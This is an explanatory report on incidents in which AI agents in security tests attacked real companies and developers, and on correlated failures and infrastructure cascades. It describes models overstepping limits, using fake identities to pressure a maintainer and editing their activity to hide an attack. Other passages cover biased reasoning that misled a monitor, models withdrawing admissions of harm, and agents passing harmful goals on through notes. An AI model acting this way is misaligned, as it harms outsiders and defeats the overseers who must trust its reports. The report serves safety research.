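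The comparison is not entirely fair to Mythos 5, because Anthropic asked the copies directly and they had not read the instruction saying that there was no internet access. Mythos 5 had read it, so it had good reason to expect a simulation at first. But evidence should gradually outweigh that expectation. If an agent starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each new piece of evidence is independent of the others and twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulation, then after seven pieces the agent should think a real system slightly more likely.

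Over a run of 1,881 actions, Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the record of the run at many points and asked the model whether they might. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the software, about 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and to almost zero by around action 1,400, when it published the software. The model seems to have foreseen possible harm when it chose its plan, then stopped recognizing it while carrying the plan out.

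Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of answers that Anthropic described as private notes. The tool that translates internal activity into words found signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions where the model had referred to a simulation. Anthropic considers this evidence weak and did not find that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

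### Changing its words without changing its actions

Anthropic then edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and reran it from chosen points in the record. When the researchers made the internet look more real just before the model committed to its plan, it wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way.

Mythos 5 changed course only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers added a line stating that the system was on the public internet and was not a copy, the model never published the software by its original route. In 22% of these reruns, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

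So Mythos 5 would stop to avoid harm, but only if it was nearly certain the harm was real. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% and continued. More generally, when Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time. If the 5% estimate had been accurate, continuing in such cases would mean hitting a real target about once in every 20 attempts.

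### Momentum

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 kept going mainly because it had already started. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were within its limits, and varied how many of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the next decision:

| Model's turns since the reminder | Reruns in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
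| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the internal research model and Opus 4.7. It may also help explain the biased reasoning, because a model inclined to continue may produce reasons that justify continuing. It fits the tests of past coding sessions too, in which models were more likely to repeat a mistake when they continued their own earlier work.

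The numbers probably overstate how quickly a live reminder would wear off. The researchers inserted the reminder into an existing record, so after three turns the model was reading a record of itself ignoring the reminder. In a live run, a reminder would usually have stopped the model immediately. The result is more worrying for rules that an agent reads once, at the start of a long task, and has already begun to bend.

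### Impossible tasks and assumed permission

The other three models show that a mistaken belief in a simulation was not the only problem. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real. When Anthropic asked, it said so 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to enter the system. It inferred this from the company's name, which nearly matched the fictional one, and from being able to reach the company's website. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

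Evidence about whether it had permission affected Opus 4.7 more than evidence about whether the company was real. The model took some action against the company in about 69% of unedited reruns, and in about 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, and most of those actions were only reading. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

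The internal research model wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning on whether the internet was real, and decided that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of its evidence to be real, while the original model judged 31% to be real in its own reasoning. It stopped by itself when it recognized a real company, but that was partly luck, because it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point.

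At least three of the four models were stuck. The research model's practice machine had shut down, the early Opus 4.6 had cut off its own, and Opus 4.7 had failed to break into its intended target after about 1,800 actions. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command to end the task did not work. In reruns where Anthropic gave the research model a way to quit without penalty, it always quit within four turns of discovering its machine was gone. A working way to quit might have prevented two of the incidents.

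### The UK AI Security Institute's case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in late July. It ran seven models on capture-the-flag exercises, 122 runs in all, and gave them internet access so they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of these runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

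In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a public software project whose developers had no link to the exercise. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

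AISI's own mistakes contributed. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the instructions wrongly told the model that the intended route was off limits, which made the exercise very difficult or impossible within the rules. But AISI notes that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its testing around October 1, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

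AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the incident on October 23. For AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation. They edited the summary Mythos 5 was using to keep track of its work, adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. After about four, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the task. Even with all 16, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 reruns. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of the 25.

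AISI's result looks worse than Anthropic's finding that unambiguous evidence stopped the model. Momentum may explain part of the difference, because Anthropic put its evidence immediately before the model's decision, while AISI put its clarifications in a summary of earlier work. The wording and the attacks also differed, so we can't tell from these two experiments whether momentum played a part.

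Järviniemi and colleagues also collected the bad arguments that Mythos 5 gave when they asked whether the maintainer was real:

- In 90% of its answers, it pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated. Many human programmers keep such files.
- In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so this route must be the intended one.
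- In 17%, it argued that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger.

In the last argument, the model treats a reason to stop as a reason to continue. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had simply been reasoning badly, some of its errors should have supported the opposite view. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

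### Do newer models behave better?

Both organizations built larger simulated tests based on the incidents. Anthropic counted runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Järviniemi and colleagues counted only runs in which a model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver harmful code (AISI) |
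|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 32% |

The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5 in both tests, although 31% and 33% are still high. These rates are hard to interpret. In Anthropic's test, an automated examiner tried to provoke bad behavior, and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in real use. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also acted harmfully only when they wrote, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Attacking a simulated company under those conditions does not show that they would attack a real one, but it does show that their good behavior depends on judging correctly whether a situation is real, which other models have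 got badly wrong.

The newer Claude models' low attack rates may be misleading too, since the models may have held back because they recognized the test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that they considered whether they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. On the other hand, when Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have attacked even more often if attacking had been easier.

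OpenAI's models got worse from one release to the next, a trend that AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its behavior in the simulations is weaker evidence of how it would act on the real internet.

### Where biased reasoning may come from

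Anthropic could not find a single cause. Training may contribute, because it happens largely in simulated environments, where a model that thinks "this is only a simulation" is usually correct. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified a reckless or dishonest act by saying that its surroundings were simulated. In one of these, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. Many of the episodes involved faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. But the behavior became rarer as training continued, which is evidence that training did not steadily reward it.

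Anthropic is more confident about a choice it made late in training. It had built some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only when it accepted failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them. Staff found the version without them much more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

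Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may favor models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, whether or not it is true. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

### Would this happen in ordinary use?

On a charitable reading, these incidents are weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic told its models to attack something, wrongly told them they could not reach the internet, and removed the safeguards. Models often stopped when given a clear statement of the facts, a clear limit or a way out. Anthropic thinks the behavior is unlikely unless someone has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

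On a less charitable reading, the models discounted harm whenever avoiding it would have interfered with the task, and the unusual setup revealed this tendency rather than causing it. False information does not explain the behavior of Opus 4.7, which knew that its target was real, or why Mythos 5's errors were all in the same direction. Anthropic also tested models on simulated software and data tasks that were unrelated to hacking but could not be finished without crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

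The setup explains why the models attacked anything at all, but the less charitable reading better explains why they continued. Attacks on strangers should therefore be rare in ordinary use, but models' habit of assuming whatever lets them continue working could appear in any long, difficult task. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data made a similar assumption, if its confession is accurate. AISI (2026) makes the same point about the growing number of long tasks that models do unsupervised. The results for Mythos 5.1 suggest that developers can reduce the habit.

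Neither reading requires a hidden goal. Anthropic found none in its four incidents, and AISI concluded that its agents were trying to solve the exercise. AISI's case comes closer to power-seeking, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. These outlasted the run, though they served the same exercise. METR's independent review will cover AISI's incident and Anthropic's four.

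In ordinary use, a developer's safeguards would also have to fail. Anthropic found that the filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But a separate monitor, which reviews a model's activity afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

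## Could many copies of one model cause the same damage at once?

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs of one security exercise. Each run used a fresh copy of the model with the same misleading instructions. Developers run many thousands of copies of a popular model at once, and all of them share the same weaknesses. A correlated failure occurs when many systems fail in the same way at the same time because they share a cause.

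### Ten failures or ten thousand

Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of deleting a customer's data this year. On average, ten will do it. If the copies fail independently, the actual number will rarely be far from ten, and the chance of 30 or more failures is about one in four million. If their failures are fully correlated, the average is still ten, but there is a 99.9% chance of no failures and a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 copies fail.

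If each failure costs $100,000, the average loss is $1 million in both cases. But the correlated copies have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 billion loss, which counts as a catastrophe here. The loss could be higher, because 10,000 customers would need help at the same time. Railway recovered one company's data in about three days, and it probably could not have done that for thousands of companies at once.

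Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much the average of many agents' errors varies. For a count of failures, it becomes

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

N is the number of copies, p is each copy's chance of failing, and ρ is the correlation between any two copies' failures, from 0 (independent) to 1 (both fail or neither does). The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far the number of failures typically falls from the average.

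| Correlation (ρ) | Average number of failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the spread ten times wider, because the formula multiplies it by the number of copies. The formula doesn't give the worst case, though. These two fleets both have an average of about ten failures a year and a correlation of about 0.1:

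- In one year out of 100, a shared problem gives every copy a 10% chance of failing, and about 1,000 fail. In other years none do.
- In almost every year, about nine copies fail. In one year out of 10,000, all of them do.

A developer could watch the second fleet for decades and conclude that its copies fail independently. Testing one copy at a time would not help either, because that measures p and gives no information about ρ.

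*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses simulated losses to estimate how much money a company with AI agents would need to set aside to cover all but the worst 1% of cases. A company with a single agent would need $2,245. With 256 agents, it would need $153 per agent if the agents were independent, but $782 per agent if they were all built on one model.

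### What makes copies fail together?

Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Language models choose their words partly at random, so copies don't always act alike, as Anthropic's replays of coding sessions showed. But anything that makes one copy more likely to fail will do the same for every copy that meets the same conditions.

Many copies of one model can cause the same damage at once when they all receive the same information. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of a small GPT model chose between two roads each day, and each road became slower as more copies chose it. When the researchers told the copies which road had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. When they also warned that other drivers might switch to that road,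 about 96% of the copies chose the other one, and the average rose to 95 minutes. A copy that switched alone would have saved 69 minutes, but the crowding continued for 100 rounds. Groups of people given the same warning split almost evenly between the roads. Claude Haiku and Gemini models also avoided the less-crowded road more after the warning, but they did not settle on one road.

An unusual event can also affect every copy at once. On December 20, 2025, a power failure turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its self-driving taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation first. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi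 risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze during an earthquake, flood or fire.

Waymo's cars were cautious, not reckless, but their trouble shows a weakness in a common safeguard for reckless agents, which is to make them ask a person before doing anything risky. The people who answer may cope with a few agents at a time but not when a whole fleet asks all at once.

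### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The clearest precedent for a shared update going wrong involved ordinary software. CrowdStrike makes a security program that large organizations install on their computers. On July 19, 2024, the company sent out an update that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices. Those were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services.

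CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the underlying fault to a version of the program released in February, almost five months before the crash. One part of the program expected 21 pieces of information, but another part supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's tests and four later updates accepted any value for the missing piece, so the program never tried to read it. The July update was the first to require a particular value, and the program crashed when it tried to read the missing piece.

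Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed, so somebody had to fix each one by hand. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reported disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals that could be monitored. Of the 1,098 affected services identified, 239 were directly involved in patient care, such as fetal monitoring and access to scans. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. The study recorded only whether systems responded over the internet, so it does not show whether any patients were harmed.

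The outage was very probably a catastrophe by the financial measure, since an average cost of about $120 per device would have brought the total to $1 billion. One faulty file caused it, without any decision by an AI system. A developer that replaces the model behind its customers' agents could similarly change the behavior of all of them on the same day, and unlike a crashed computer, an agent with a new fault would keep working.

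### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Using models from several companies would protect against many models failing at once only if those models fail in different ways, and on factual questions they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies.

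Later work points the same way:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
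- Ross and colleagues asked seven models how they would trade in 64 market scenarios. They calculated that averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half of the unexplained variation in a single model's trades. More capable pairs of models were more alike.

Whether a shared tendency does harm can depend on the information the models receive. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that language models with accurate information brought prices closer to their true value. But when every model read commentary claiming the true value was lower than it looked, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

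None of these studies measured destructive actions. Models may share factual errors because they learned from similar text, while their willingness to cross a boundary depends more on how each company trained them. Cheating rates varied widely in Gray Swan's tests, which supports this. Using models from different companies might therefore limit recklessness more than factual mistakes, though a difference in average rates doesn't show whether two models would fail on the same occasion.

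### Can copies catch each other's mistakes?

A group of agents could be safer than a single agent if its members checked each other's work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) with teams of nine copies of the same Claude model, one managing and eight writing code. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The researchers deliberately made it impossible to meet both goals, to see which one the agents would sacrifice.

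Teams sacrificed patients more often than single agents did. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single copy with Claude Mythos Preview, and 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7. With two less capable models, the gap was 5 points or less. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a task that involved recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was 3 points, the smallest of the five models.

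Much of the problem in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, or to fix it when they saw that it missed patients. Statistically, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less in the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change anyone's code, and to give the whole team a written safety specification.

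*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person but drew on a shared resource. In one test, agents working for different researchers shared a limited computing budget. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single copy serving everyone achieved 64%. In larger teams, many agents did nothing. Some agents also interfered with other people's work. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall, so scoring the group as a whole could reward agents for interfering.

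These failures come from how the researchers divided the work, so strictly speaking they are not correlated failures. Both studies found ways to reduce them. The failures do show that adding eight copies does not add eight independent safety checks.

The same problem affects automated monitors. Dung and Mai point out that layers of protection help only to the extent that they fail in different circumstances. Three safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in 100 will together miss one in a million if their failures are independent, but one in 100 if they all miss the same actions. In the security incidents, Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning also misled the monitor that reviewed its work.

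Agents can also pass on bad behavior through saved notes. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a harmful goal that it could not carry out at the time. An ordinary agent later started an unrelated task with access to the first agent's notes. In 58% of runs, the first agent wrote down its goal and the second acted on it. In one scenario, the second agent deleted a team's only copy of its operating instructions. When the researchers gave the first agent only a description of its values, with no explicit goal, the rate was 18%. Some goals survived 100 sessions of unrelated work.

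An agent that deliberately passes its goal on to a successor is more than reckless, and the researchers had to create that agent artificially. The second agent is more relevant here, because it had no harmful goal and still did damage by acting on a note. If thousands of copies read the same notes, one bad entry could affect them all, and restarting the agents would not remove it.

### What would limit the damage?

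Random variation between copies only partly limits the damage. Error-incoherence, the inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues measured, means that a shared trigger is unlikely to make every copy fail. But if a trigger gives each of the 10,000 copies a 40% chance of doing something destructive, about 4,000 will still do it. Inconsistent errors cancel out only when they go in opposite directions, as when one trading agent buys too much and another too little. Errors such as deleting databases don't offset each other, so their damage accumulates.

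Releasing updates in stages is more effective against faults that appear immediately. If a new version makes every copy fail, trying it first on 1% of a fleet of 10,000 limits the failures to 100 copies. CrowdStrike already released its main program in stages before its outage, but not the type of update that caused the outage. It now releases those updates in stages too. The crashes were so obvious that a staged release would probably have caught the fault early.

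A staged release protects much less against a fault that needs a rare trigger. CrowdStrike's February version contained the hidden mismatch and passed through every stage without trouble. A new AI model could likewise behave well throughout its release, then fail everywhere when a storm or a badly worded instruction reaches all the copies.

Suppose a company divides its 10,000 copies evenly among four suppliers whose models fail independently. If one supplier's model fails everywhere, the company has 2,500 failures instead of 10,000. Such failures would happen about four times as often as with a single supplier, but all four models would fail together only once in a trillion years. Correlated errors between suppliers would make a joint failure more likely. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that critical functions may depend on a few cloud and model providers, so agents from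 different suppliers could still share a single point of failure.

Developers can also make copies of one model behave differently. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), by the same researchers as the road experiment, studied agents that sent jobs to two servers. After learning that one server had recovered from a failure, all the remaining Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose it and left the other idle. Giving each agent a different number, with no instructions for using it, led agents running a GPT model and agents running a Gemini model to spread out their jobs. This should help when agents only need to avoid making the same choice, but it would do little if every copy wrongly believed that it should delete a database.

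Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the dangers of a single shared algorithm are smaller than critics suppose. Their main example is hiring, where the number of jobs is fixed, so a shared algorithm changes which applicants are rejected but not how many. That argument does not apply to destructive agents, because the number of databases they can delete is not fixed.

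They also argue that flaws may be easier to find and correct when everyone uses the same system, and this point does apply here. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo responded to the blackout by improving the software in all its cars. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also stop every copy at once, and a reckless agent would not resist. Nobody can stop every copy of a model that people have downloaded.

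### Christiano's "correlated automation failure"

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) presents the best-known argument that correlated failures could end in permanent disaster. It describes a world that relies on AI systems, some of which have learned in training to seek influence. These systems behave well as long as being useful gains them influence. Eventually, society becomes so dependent on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems then have less reason to cooperate, because they care more about controlling what comes after a collapse.

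Christiano expects the collapse to begin when society is already vulnerable, such as during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems go wrong in response to a local shock and make it worse. This pushes more systems into conditions unlike those they were trained for, and they fail too. Frightened people also make mistakes. Christiano calls the general pattern a "correlated automation failure".

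Much of this could happen without any influence-seeking. Reckless agents can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, and copies of one model are likely to find the same conditions unfamiliar. Christiano's worry about dependence also applies, since people may no longer be able to do the work they have handed over to machines.

Reckless agents differ from influence-seeking systems in two ways. They have no reason to behave well until recovery becomes impossible, so they should also fail during smaller shocks, when people can still learn from the damage. They also don't defend themselves afterwards. Christiano thinks a catastrophe caused by influence-seeking systems differs from an ordinary accident mainly because the systems remain powerful and people probably can't get rid of them. People could switch off reckless agents, so the remaining danger is that hospitals, power grids and food supplies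 might depend on the agents too heavily to run without them for long enough to recover.

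## How could damage by an agent spread through power grids, cloud services and other infrastructure?

One agent can do widespread damage without thousands of copies failing too. If it disables part of a power grid or a cloud service, it may start a cascade, in which each failure disables other parts of the system or overloads them with extra work until they also fail.

### A cascade on three power lines

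Suppose three lines bring power to a city. Each carries 80 units and can carry at most 100. If an agent cuts one line, the other two must carry all 240 units, or 120 each, so both fail and the city loses power. If each line had started with 60 units, the remaining two would have carried 90 each and kept working.

| Load on each line at first | After one line is cut | After two lines are cut |
|---|---|---|
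| 80 | 120 (fails) | 240 (fails) |
| 60 | 90 (holds) | 180 (fails) |
| 30 | 45 (holds) | 90 (holds) |

The operator can also stop a cascade by disconnecting some customers, which engineers call load-shedding. If three lines each carry 80 units and one fails, disconnecting 40 units of demand immediately would keep the other 200 supplied. If the operator waits until a second line fails, the last line can carry only 100 units, so the operator must disconnect 140.

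Real grids are less tidy. Power does not divide evenly between lines, and an overloaded line may last for many minutes before it fails.

### The North American blackout of August 2003

On August 14, 2003, a cascading power failure blacked out much of the northeastern United States and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. No AI system was involved. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose control-room alarm software stalled at about 2:14 p.m. The operators did not realize this and took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well.

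The server running the software failed at 2:41 p.m. A backup server automatically took over its work, including the stalled alarm program, and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server and believed they had fixed the problem, but they did not check with the operators, and the alarms stayed frozen.

Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three major lines shut down after touching trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. None of the three was carrying more power than its emergency limit, but each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Neighboring companies and a nuclear plant phoned to report trouble, but for most of that time FirstEnergy's operators thought the fault was in someone else's system.

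At 4:05 p.m. another major line shut down while carrying more than 120% of its rated load. By 4:13 p.m., over 500 generating units at 265 power plants had stopped. The Task Force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 could have averted the blackout. This was about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts of demand in the affected area. FirstEnergy had no automatic system to disconnect it, and its operators did not try to do so by hand.

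Protective relays helped spread the cascade. A relay measures a line's current and voltage and disconnects the line when it detects a fault. The line that shut down at 4:05 had no fault, but heavy current at low voltage produces readings much like those of a distant short circuit. Relays disconnected another thirteen important lines in a similar way over the next five minutes. Without these disconnections, the lines might have lasted another 20 to 30 minutes, perhaps long enough for somebody to act.

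Other relays helped end the cascade by disconnecting the long lines between Pennsylvania and New York, which separated the failing northeast from areas that could still balance supply and demand. Most of New England also kept its power, because it had enough generation of its own and quickly cut power to some customers.

### Normal accidents

Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, a sociological study of dangerous technologies, argues that some systems make serious accidents close to inevitable. These systems meet two conditions, which AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarizes:

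- **Complex interaction.** No single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action.
- **Tight coupling.** Once a process has started, it has to finish within a certain time, which leaves little chance to step in.

Perrow also argues that extra warnings and safeguards can create new kinds of accident by making a system more complex. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

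The 2003 blackout fits Perrow's theory only in part. The grid was tightly coupled, and the relays meant to protect it made things worse. But the Task Force concluded that people could have prevented the blackout, and one of the precautions, trimming trees, was simple. Perrow's conditions describe where a small error can become a disaster more convincingly than they prove that the disaster had to happen.

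### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

A closer example is the outage that began late on October 19, 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers and storage to other companies. It took many apps and websites offline, including ChatGPT. The outage happened because automated programs interfered with one another, not because a component broke down.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what happened. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services use. To find it, they look up its address in DNS, the internet's address book. One program regularly wrote new plans for these addresses, and three copies of another program put the plans into effect. AWS used three copies so that the updates would continue if one failed. That night:

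1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. A faster copy put a much newer plan into effect.
3. The slow copy, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The fast copy carried out its routine cleanup of old plans and deleted the one now in use.

DynamoDB now had no address in its Northern Virginia region, and the automation could not repair the record. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but the outage lasted another twelve hours.

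The delay came from the services that depended on DynamoDB. A system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its connections to them. When it tried to reconnect, there were so many servers that its attempts timed out before they finished and went back in the queue. Later, new virtual computers started before their network connections were ready. Automatic health checks then failed on working equipment and removed it from service.

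Engineers had no established procedure for the server problem. They eventually solved it by limiting incoming requests and restarting the management system, and they switched off the automatic process that was removing healthy equipment.

The copies that AWS ran for reliability made the outage possible, as Perrow would have predicted. But the changes AWS announced suggest a reason to be less pessimistic than Perrow. One limits how much capacity the health checks can remove, and another slows incoming work when the queue grows. Both loosen the coupling, which gives people more time to notice a mistake.

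### Did an AI agent cause the December 2025 interruption?

In December 2025, AWS had a much smaller interruption that may have involved an AI agent. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system used by customers. According to The Decoder's summary, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. In the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said such tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them. The change did not need the usual approval from a second person.

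Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on AWS, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. The Financial Times described another incident, involving a different AI tool, but Amazon denies that this incident affected AWS.

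GeekWire points out that Amazon sells such agents, which makes stories about outages caused by AI especially unwelcome to the company. It also notes that the original article already included Amazon's main defense.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Excessive permissions explain why the agent could delete the environment but not why it chose to, and Amazon's reply does not address that choice. Neither account establishes what the agent knew about the consequences, so it is unclear whether it was reckless or mistaken. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which would help in either case.

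The interruption stayed small largely because the agent deleted a tool for tracking spending, which few other services are likely to need. By contrast, deleting one plan for DynamoDB's addresses in October disrupted much of an AWS region.

### What would an agent with operational control add?

None of this requires AI, but an agent that could operate a grid or a cloud service directly would add to the danger in several ways.

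An agent could cause damage faster than people can respond. In the 2003 Northeast blackout, an hour passed between the loss of FirstEnergy's first major line and the point when the blackout could no longer be stopped. The operators failed to use that hour, but an agent that switched off many lines within a minute would leave them far less time to respond.

An agent could also act at many sites at once. Grid operators plan for the loss of any single major part. After losing a line, FirstEnergy was supposed to rearrange its system within 30 minutes so that it could survive losing another. An agent that cut two lines in the same minute would leave no time to do this. In the three-line example, a starting load of 60 is safe if one line fails but not if two do.

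An agent with enough authority could override the equipment meant to contain its mistakes. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that does this by loosening a power grid's safety limits.

A badly specified goal can make a cascade more likely long before anything fails. An agent told to lower the cost of each unit of power delivered could raise the load on the three lines from 60 units to 80, which delivers a third more power with the same equipment. If a line fails once in five years, the agent may produce excellent results for five years before a failure blacks out the city. An agent rewarded for fewer alarms could make them less sensitive, leaving operators without warning of a problem, as FirstEnergy's were.

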